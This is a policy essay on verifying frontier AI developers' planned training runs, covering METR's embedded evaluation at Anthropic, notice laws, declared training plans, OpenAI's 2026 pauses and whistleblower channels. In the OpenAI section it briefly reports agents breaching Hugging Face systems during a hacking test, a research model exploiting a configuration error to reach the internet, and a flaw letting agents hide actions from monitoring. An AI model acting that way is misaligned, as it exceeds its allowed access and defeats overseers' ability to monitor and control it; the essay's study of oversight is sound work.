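METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, Anthropic provided measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test results for internal models, and interviews with staff. It also provided forecasts of how future models would perform, which are direct evidence of what a company expects from models it has not finished.

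The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the evaluators learned of three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs had ended between July and October. Including these models raised the estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

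METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It considered this figure very uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An outsider who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic used for training would therefore have had no reason to think its progress had doubled in speed.

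Even with inside access, the evaluators found that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Infobae reports that the evaluators changed their minds several times about what might slow the company down over the next year.

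The public learned far less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a road map. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. A regulator that can send its own people may accept this, but a rival state would probably want to see the evidence itself.

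### Which arrangements cover planned training

That assessment was separate from the "embedded evaluators" Anthropic committed to in September 2026, who are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives them the job of checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. This plainly covers training under way. Amodei doesn't mention future runs when describing the role, but he calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and verifying a promise to slow down requires learning something about what the company plans to do next.

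The arrangement began soon afterwards, and by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but is willing to share them case by case.

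These exceptions do not include training schedules or compute budgets, so the six evaluators could probably have checked in December whether Anthropic was keeping its promise to delay its next pre-training run. It is less certain that they could have published the details, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified.

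Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and their reported work does not include reviewing planned training. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needed approval to publish. Work with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was at an early stage.

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's essay by saying that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His pledge was no more explicit about future training runs than Amodei's. A month later, NDTV carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

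The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, has a broader reach but is vaguer. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor who examined only finished models.

State laws can require audits, and Illinois's SB 315, for example, includes audit duties. How much an audit reveals about a developer's plans depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework has a reason to examine future training runs only if the framework makes promises about them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework but not to hire an auditor.

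Many AI rules apply when a company "deploys" a model, which could leave out models that only its own staff use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Under a broad reading, a law could cover an unreleased model such as Model 4, but not a training run that has only been budgeted for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies at regular intervals, so its timing doesn't depend on releases. That seems a better starting point for outsiders interested in plans, because a company always has plans, even when it is not about to release anything.

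### Whether auditors see only what they are shown

An obvious objection to relying on audits is that a developer controls what its auditors see. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's published reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei offered embedded evaluators as a remedy, but Anthropic chose those too. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has also admitted that its 2025 review practices would not have held up against a developer that tried to game them.

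The volume of material is a problem for auditors even when the developer is honest. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the risk reviews, training documents and incident reports. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and a process backed by decades of experience.

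Auditors can address this objection by comparing sources that different people produced for different reasons. METR, for example, compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Auditors can also rely on a developer's material without accepting its conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public material, and concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

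Auditors also need to check interviews against records, because staff accounts alone can greatly overstate progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, while the test results showed the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because one person's productivity differs from the company's.

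Comparing staff accounts with records is most effective against a project that uses a lot of resources. If a developer secretly gave 5% of the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples to an undeclared run for 90 days, the run would use about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Somebody would have to reserve the chips, assign engineers and account for the spending. An auditor could ask two engineers separately what they worked on in October and check their answers against the schedule and, if they were genuine, the cluster's logs. To hide the run, the developer would have to falsify all these records consistently and persuade everyone involved to keep quiet. NDTV reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Employees are unlikely to contradict their employer in front of a manager, and even in private they may hesitate without legal protection.

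The same method is much less effective at detecting a concealed motive. Suppose three executives intend to sell the flaw-finding model to an intelligence agency, and everyone else at the company believes it is for hospitals. The engineers would describe a defensive product in good faith, and the project documents would match their account. An auditor could compare every record with every interview and find no discrepancy, unless one of the three had written down the real plan or decided to talk about it.

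## Training plans declared in advance

A verifier can require a developer to describe a training run before it starts, then compare the run with the description. This is more direct than looking for the developer's plans in its internal records, which contain only what staff happened to write down for their own use. The developer can still lie, but it has to choose the lie before it knows how the run will go or which parts the verifier will examine.

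### Laws about planned training

The United States briefly had a requirement of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered companies developing, "or demonstrating an intent to develop", powerful models that could threaten national security. They had to tell the federal government about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training them. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

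In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Officials would have had some warning of runs planned long ahead, but not of sudden ones. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples passes that threshold in 29 days, so a company that started a run just after one report could have crossed it two months before the next. The department never made the rule final, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

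The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They have two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because a company might try to avoid knowing, the Commission expects providers, under its July 2025 guidelines, to estimate the compute before a large pre-training run. The estimate can be based on the chips, time and utilisation, or on the numbers of weights and tokens, and should be accurate to within 30%.

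If a provider made its estimate on the day the run started and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the example cluster could already have performed 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost five times the threshold. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It reveals roughly how large the run is, but not what data it uses or what the model is for.

California's SB 53 also refers to intentions, since it covers developers that have started training a model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. But it doesn't require them to announce a run beforehand. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the choices California is still making about how to implement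 the law to matter well beyond the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and the Illinois law as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which amounts to notice of planned training.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, and two of the proposals before it deal with models that already exist. A House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government could block a model's release or use if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block,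 which would require asking a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties that include testing, safety plans and incident reports, but not notice before training. Amodei's second essay on pacing goes considerably further than his company's draft, since it includes risk assessments before training and a power to block internal runs.

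### What a training plan contains

Harack and colleagues, a group based mainly at Oxford, describe a much fuller declaration. Their training plan contains the data, algorithms and hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and number of steps). It also contains the starting weights or, for a new model, a source of randomness, such as a seed, that will generate them. As with training records, including these keeps the developer from passing off a continued run as a new one. Anyone with the plan and enough chips should be able to produce the same model, apart from small differences caused by hardware noise.

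A regulator could use such a plan to apply rules to a model's ingredients before training begins. Examples from Harack and colleagues include a ban on data that would help someone build weapons, a ban on reinforcement learning methods that produce agents able to plan far ahead, and a cap on compute. They also point out that rules about data have a weakness, because a model might learn enough to be dangerous from widely known science.

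Even a plan that is complete in this sense has no entry for the model's intended use. A regulator could add one, but observing the run would not show whether it was accurate, because the same data and reward can produce a tool for hospitals or for people who break into hospital computers.

A partial plan may be enough for some rules, and developers would find it easier to accept than a full one. To check a promise like Anthropic's to delay pre-training until January, for example, a verifier would need to know which run the promise covered, when the run would start and which chips it would use, but wouldn't need the training data.

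### Examining a plan in confidence

A complete training plan describes how to build a model that doesn't exist yet, so a competitor who obtained it could try to finish first. Harack and colleagues propose examining plans in a neutral data centre, ideally in a third country, where both sides have checked the equipment, staff and security. Automated tests would search the plan for violations. Both sides would read the testing code before it ran, but the verifier would never see the developer's data.

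If the tests couldn't settle a question, a human assessor could look at parts of the plan that the developer had agreed to show, and send out a single bit for each judgement, indicating whether the plan was compliant. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. They also consider having assessors live on an isolated site, though they think this would be unworkable in most cases. They doubt that a person could add much to what the tools find in a training set, which may run to petabytes.

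The tests are a weak point. They would have to examine the code as well as the data, because a few lines of code could make the software load a different dataset halfway through the run. Harack and colleagues think such tests need to improve enormously before states could rely on them in an important agreement. The neutral data centre also has security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

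### Locking the chips until approval

A developer can still run something else after its plan has been examined. Harack and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement called greenlighting, in which the training hardware stays locked until the plan has passed. The licensing authority then issues a signed licence cryptographically tied to the plan, so neither is valid without the other.

Locks that open with a licence look fairly practical for future chips. Making an unlocked chip follow the declared plan is much harder, and Harack and colleagues call this speculative. The hardware would have to detect data or settings that differed from the plan, then either stop or keep evidence for inspectors. It would also have to tolerate a normal rate of digital errors across tens of thousands of chips. A shared data centre that runs only approved plans would avoid the long wait for new chips, but the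 developer would have to train there.

The parties also have to decide who controls the licences. If the developer does, and the verifier only watches each one being issued, the developer can leave the agreement with all its hardware working. Giving control to the verifier would mean that a developer who left could lose the use of its hardware, but the verifier could also hold up legitimate work for political reasons. A third option is to split the signing key between the parties. If all of them had to sign, each would have a veto, and destroying one share of the key would end all future licensing.

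### Following one plan

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with one trillion weights on 52 trillion tokens, using the 100,000-chip cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It gives the verifier hashes of its data, code, settings and random seed, along with the start date and the expected compute.

The verifier can check the arithmetic before training starts. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^13, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chip formula gives the same figure. If the plan had listed only 20 trillion tokens, training would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier could ask what the other 1.9 × 10^26 was for.

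Tests in the neutral data centre find a collection of papers on nerve agents. The developer removes it, submits new hashes, and gets a licence for the revised plan. On day 30 its engineers discover that one data source is full of garbled text. They submit an amendment replacing it, and the verifier keeps both versions.

After the run, the verifier compares the first saved weights with the seed, recomputes a few randomly chosen segments, and confirms that the data matches the hashes. It also compares the total compute with the plan. The two figures will never agree exactly, so the rules need a tolerance, but even a small percentage of a large run is a lot of compute. A tolerance of 10% on this plan is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three undeclared runs at the EU's threshold. The verifier would therefore have to account for the chip time behind any difference, even one within the tolerance.

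Stopping early shouldn't count as a violation, since developers often abandon disappointing runs. But a dishonest developer could then submit ten plans and carry out one, and no one else would know which one it had intended. Requiring each plan to reserve particular chips for particular dates would limit this, because two large runs can't use the same chips at the same time. Fine-tuning the finished model would need a new plan, but Harack and colleagues regard fine-tuning as nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of the weights have spread, because it takes so little compute.

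### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Nobody has tried this procedure on a frontier model. Outsiders have instead had voluntary announcements, including several that OpenAI made in 2026 about training it was stopping or postponing.

In July, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of an unfinished model called Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. A White House official confirmed that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The official's confirmation is independent evidence that OpenAI told the government the same thing it told the public, but not that any training had stopped.

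On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had finished a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems.

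The wording didn't cover pre-training, or reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping. In a post the following month, OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that the large run had restarted four days earlier, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI now described the large run as "restarted" after being "previously paused", but in August it had called the same run "planned", which suggests that it hadn't yet begun. This may just be loose writing, but an outsider had no plan on file to check whether the run had begun before the pause.

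Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the resumption until 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Anyone relying on its announcements would probably have believed for three weeks that training was still paused.

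| What OpenAI stopped or postponed | When it resumed | When OpenAI announced this | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | By 18 August | 18 August, together with the pause itself | Unknown |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

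Other training was continuing, so hardware readings could not have confirmed these announcements, just as they could not have confirmed Anthropic's delay. A verifier would have needed to know which job was the "largest planned" run, and only OpenAI knew that.

The cost of the pauses was equally hard to check. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated the compute cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company could know its total spending. OpenAI's motives are only slightly clearer. Its August post presented the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown, while the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These statements are compatible, but they don't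 show how much the attack mattered to the decision.

It still seems likely that OpenAI paused some training. Lying would have been risky because many of its researchers would have recognised a false announcement. The company also gave specific dates and admitted that other work was continuing. The announcements are much weaker evidence of how much training stopped or what OpenAI planned to do next.

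Outside reviewers also had incomplete information. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. They can see source code, training data, and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes access that does not explicitly include training schedules or compute budgets, and he argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if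 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. If these assessors had been in place in August, they could probably have identified the run on hold, but they might not have been free to disclose it.

In September, OpenAI also committed to slowing or stopping work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. Training belongs to the research stage, so these reviews come after much of the training has happened. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a system is safe enough. Companies can withdraw such promises, too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew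 its ability to control them.

### Changing plans, delays and undeclared chips

Developers could reasonably object that research doesn't follow a plan. In August, OpenAI improved its reward models and began applying its alignment techniques at more stages of training. Under a strict system of locks, changes like these might have had to wait for approval even though they were meant to make the models safer. Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty Shavit noted, which is that much of the data doesn't exist yet when the plan is declared.

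A plan can allow for this by fixing the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring code and a limit on compute, while leaving the model's attempts open. Developers could file amendments as they went along, and would never need permission to stop a run. The amendments would show when a developer changed its mind and about what. But a looser plan reveals less about what the developer intends, and one that permits any reward and any data is little more informative than an EU notice.

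Approval also takes time, and a competitor outside the system wouldn't have to wait. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can survive delays of 11 days or two weeks, but OpenAI chose those delays and could end them at any time. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring plans only for very large runs, and the developer could use its chips for smaller jobs while it waits. Harack and colleagues also suggest starting with checks after training and adding checks at earlier stages over time. Until then, a developer could finish a forbidden run before anyone caught it.

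If the aim is only to learn what developers intend, a less burdensome option is to let them file a plan and start training without waiting for approval. The hashes would still commit the developer to its declared plan, so the verifier could compare the plan with the run later. This would give up the power to prevent a dangerous run but keep most of the evidence about intentions.

The objection that a plan covers only declared hardware is harder to answer. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80% of a country's chips, and conclude that whether the other 20% matters depends on what the agreement is for. It would matter a lot for a compute threshold. If a developer had 125,000 chips and the system covered 100,000, the other 25,000 could pass 10^25 FLOP in less than 12 days without any plan on file.

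Scher and Thiergart reply that verifiers should locate the chips first, then apply compute accounting to every site that could support a large run. But this works only for chips that verifiers have found. A developer with a secret data centre could file accurate plans for every run on its known chips and still hide a run at the secret site.

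## What employees know and how it reaches outsiders

A secret data centre still needs people to build it, run it and decide what to train there, and any of them could tell an outsider about it. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that staff elsewhere in the supply chain may know about an undeclared site. People can also report things that no instrument records, such as what an executive said in a meeting about next year's model. But most employees know only part of a plan, and the best-known public disclosures so far have mostly been about other things.

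### Who knows what

Companies divide the work differently, but the jobs themselves suggest roughly who could help with each of the five questions:

| Role | What they are likely to know | Questions they can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Budget, purpose, and the conditions for going ahead | What is the training for? What will it train next? |
| Compute allocators, who divide chips between projects | Size, dates and code name of each reservation | What could it train? Is it training now? What will it train next? |
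| Research leads | Model design, objective, results so far | What has it trained, and on what? What is the training for? What will it train next? |
| Data and environment builders | The data or tasks they made, and the deadline | What has it trained, and on what? (the data) What is the training for? What will it train next? |
| Safety staff | Abilities of finished and half-trained models | What has it trained, and on what? (the models) What is the training for? |
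| Contractors | One batch of data or tasks | What has it trained, and on what? (a fragment of the data) |
| Data-centre staff | Number of chips, power supply, how busy the site is | What could it train? Is it training now? |

The most senior employee isn't always the best source on future training. Many reinforcement learning tasks have to exist before the run that uses them, so someone writing them in October may know about a run planned for January. A compute allocator may know how many chips the run will get and when it will start. Neither necessarily knows why the company wants the model. An executive may know why but have only a vague idea of the training data.

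Some plans are hard to confine to a few people. When Anthropic postponed its pre-training run, it was also moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work, and all of them had some reason to ask what was happening.

A developer can divide a project so that each group knows only what it needs for its own part. In the earlier example of the flaw-finding model, only three executives know who the real customer is. The environment builders might see only their own tasks about breaking into networks. The compute allocators see that 20,000 chips are reserved for "Project Heron" from 1 February, and the data-centre staff see that chips are busy.

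An inspector who questioned all of them could still learn something by combining their answers. If an environment builder also knows the name Heron, the inspector can connect the tasks to the run's size and start date, a connection that perhaps no one below the executives has made.

Compartments also reduce the number of people who could give a plan away. If *k* people know about it, and each independently has a probability *p* of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

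| Chance that each person tells | 3 people know | 30 people know | 300 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 79% | over 99.9% |

The figures for three people are probably too high, because the developer can pick its most loyal employees. People in a large group also influence one another, so one resignation may encourage the others, and one firing may silence them.

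### From noticing to being checked

Suppose a company has publicly promised not to start pre-training before January. In early December, an employee who allocates its compute sees a reservation labelled "evaluation" for 30,000 chips over 90 days. She will notice a problem only if she knows about the promise and knows that evaluations rarely need so many chips for so long.

She then has to judge whether it matters. The label may be a mistake, or the promise may not cover the job. Anthropic's real delay, for example, applied to a single run. She could ask a colleague, but that might reveal her suspicion. A plan is also harder to judge than an act, because nobody has broken the promise yet and the company may cancel the reservation.

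An employee who decides to report what she knows has to choose whom to tell and whether to give her name. An anonymous report protects her, but the person who receives it can't easily confirm that she works where she claims to. Giving her name makes her report easier to believe, but it also makes it easier for her employer to punish her.

Finally, someone has to check what the employee says. An auditor could look up a job label, a chip count or a start date in the company's scheduling system, but couldn't look up whether the leadership ever meant to keep a promise. The company may also drop a plan once it learns that the plan has been reported. An auditor who arrives later would then find no run, and a true report would look false unless the scheduling system kept the cancelled reservation.

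Each step loses some reports. If an employee had a 50% chance of getting through each of the five steps (noticing, judging, choosing a channel, being believed and being checked), about 3% of the things worth reporting would be confirmed.

### Where employees can take it

Companies generally prefer employees to raise concerns internally. This can fix a problem quickly, but outsiders learn about the problem only if the company tells them. OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for sending reports to the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them, and for saying little about how it protects people who make reports. Staff who lose their jobs may also lose large future payouts.

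A regulator with legal authority over the matter can often demand the records needed to check a report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying people who report secret AI projects, following the model of the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. That formula would work badly for reports of plans, because if a report stops a forbidden run before it starts, there may be no penalty to share.

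Journalists can't force companies to hand over records, but they can compare accounts from many sources and keep those sources' names confidential. Their published reports also reach other companies and governments, which may never see a confidential report to a regulator.

Resigning publicly means giving up a job, which is decent evidence that the person is sincere but not that they are right. It also ends their access to inside information, so what they know about the developer's plans quickly goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in mid-November 2026 could have honestly described a pre-training run due that month, and the description would have been wrong two weeks later.

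All these channels require that employees can contact someone safely, which may not be possible under a government that wants to keep its AI project secret. Baker and colleagues observe that ordinary encryption doesn't protect someone who is being filmed or whose computer the employer has tampered with. They suggest that the verifier secure a building near the developer's offices, and that the developer send relevant employees there at regular intervals. Because the visits would be routine, they wouldn't reveal which employees had something to report.

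### Interviews by inspectors

Inspectors who can question staff don't have to wait for somebody to come forward. They can also learn from employees who, as Baker and colleagues explain, may know a fact that contradicts the developer's declarations without realising that it does. The compute allocator in the example might never have heard of the promise, but if an inspector asked her to list the ten largest reservations for December, her answer would still expose the problem.

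*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI under which the United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or who now work on similar ones. The two countries would also place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where former AI researchers work. The treaty would protect people, including contractors and suppliers, who report "actual, attempted, or planned violations". Because this covers planned violations, an employee could report a forbidden training run before it started and still be protected.

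The draft's estimates suggest that the number of people to interview is manageable. Six companies' published lists of contributors to leading models total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top developers have about 5,000 technical staff, allowing for companies that publish no such list. They also quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. An inspector who held two interviews a day for 200 days a year could see 400 people, so 13 inspectors could interview all 5,000 in a year. Establishing that the list is complete would be harder, because tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

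Proposals differ on who should be present when researchers are interviewed. The draft treaty would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Their arrangement seems much more likely to produce candid answers, since few people would describe a secret state project in front of an official of that state. But governments may accept only interviews they can oversee.

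Harack and colleagues are sceptical of interviews and whistleblower programmes when the stakes are high. An interview reveals a violation only if the person knows about it and wants to disclose it, and a state can make sure that the people who know are loyal or unavailable. Interviews can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, so a state might never agree to thorough ones.

In a more careful proposed scheme, the developer's side would designate a group of people who are certain to know the relevant facts, and each would travel regularly and separately to a neutral facility. To protect other secrets, each person might report only "violation" or "no violation", and both sides would receive only the combined result. This would protect individuals fairly well but could leave the verifier with little to act on. If 200 people took part and each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation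 out of error or spite, an honest developer would get at least one such report 87% of the time, and about two on average. One genuine report would raise that average to about three.

Even under this scheme, a state could hide the forbidden work from the designated group, or privately threaten members or their families. Computer systems could prove that particular people had seen particular documents, which would help against concealment but not threats. A state could also demonstrate the staff controls it declares, such as background checks and travel limits, but this wouldn't prove that it hasn't added secret loyalty tests. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes can work in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

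A private developer in a democracy falls somewhere between these cases. It can fire and sue employees, but it can't imprison them or easily stop them from working for a competitor. Interviews should therefore reveal more at such a company than in a state project, although we can only guess how much more until someone tries them.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, one of which directly covers plans. At least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was "active or planned". He thinks this would be cheap but useless against a very competent adversary. Its main effect might be to give the signatories a personal reason to ask questions before signing. He also mentions lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. At best, inspectors could use a bad result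 to decide where to look next.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and automated checks to work better in organisations that have declared themselves. This is an informal judgement that doesn't come from a trial, but it fits the evidence from hardware, because telemetry and training records cover only the chips that verifiers know about, and a person can reveal the others.

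### Mulligan's case for human sources

An intelligence service can recruit an insider who stays in the job and keeps reporting as plans change. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make such sources more valuable. Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, published the article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views in it are his own.

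Satellite images were once available only to countries with space programmes, and now anyone can buy them. Mulligan expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection widely available too, so that every major power will have good technical intelligence and none will gain much of a lead from it. He thinks the lead will come from information that only human sources can reach. His examples are information on computers with no outside connection, the intentions of foreign leaders, and switches for turning off AI systems, which their designers would hide from the AI.

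Mulligan's example of leaders' intentions is directly relevant to training plans, but he mostly asserts it. A hacker or an auditor could read a plan's budgets and reservations without speaking to anyone, so his claim is more convincing for motives than for plans. Even on motives, a human source usually knows only what a leader has told other people, and the leader may have misled colleagues or may not have decided.

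Mulligan acknowledges that AI weakens human sources in one way, by making false reports easier to produce. A fabricator can give a language model the names, structure and past work of an organisation and ask for plausible secrets, running the model on a private computer to avoid detection. The model can also make matching documents and photographs. A false training plan would be fairly easy to produce because so much about chips, data centres and model sizes is public, and a language model can make sure that the figures for weights, tokens and chip-days are consistent with each other.

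Suppose 100 people offer an intelligence service secrets about AI developers, and five of them are genuine sources. If the service accepts 90% of genuine sources and 10% of false ones, it accepts 4.5 genuine sources and 9.5 false ones on average, so about a third of those accepted are genuine. If AI helps false sources pass vetting and raises their acceptance rate to 30%, the genuine share falls to about 14%.

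Mulligan's remedy is to use AI for vetting as well. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he doubts it would do as well in the field. Officers can also test a source over time, such as by asking about a run whose details they already know. They need some technical training for this, and Mulligan worries that officers without it may not recognise valuable information about AI when they hear it.

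A government that gets a true report may still be unable to use it publicly, because evidence from a spy can reveal who the spy is. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. An intelligence service might know that a rival plans a forbidden training run but be unwilling to show its evidence to an international body, which would then have to judge the claim without it.

### What AI employees have disclosed

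*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that in 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked for the freedom to raise concerns, but they did not disclose what any company planned to train.

That July, insiders complained about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, according to Transformer. The dispute was about what the written agreements meant, so an official could investigate it by reading them. Outsiders learned nothing about future training from it either, but if employees believe they need their employer's permission to report a concern, the absence of reports is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

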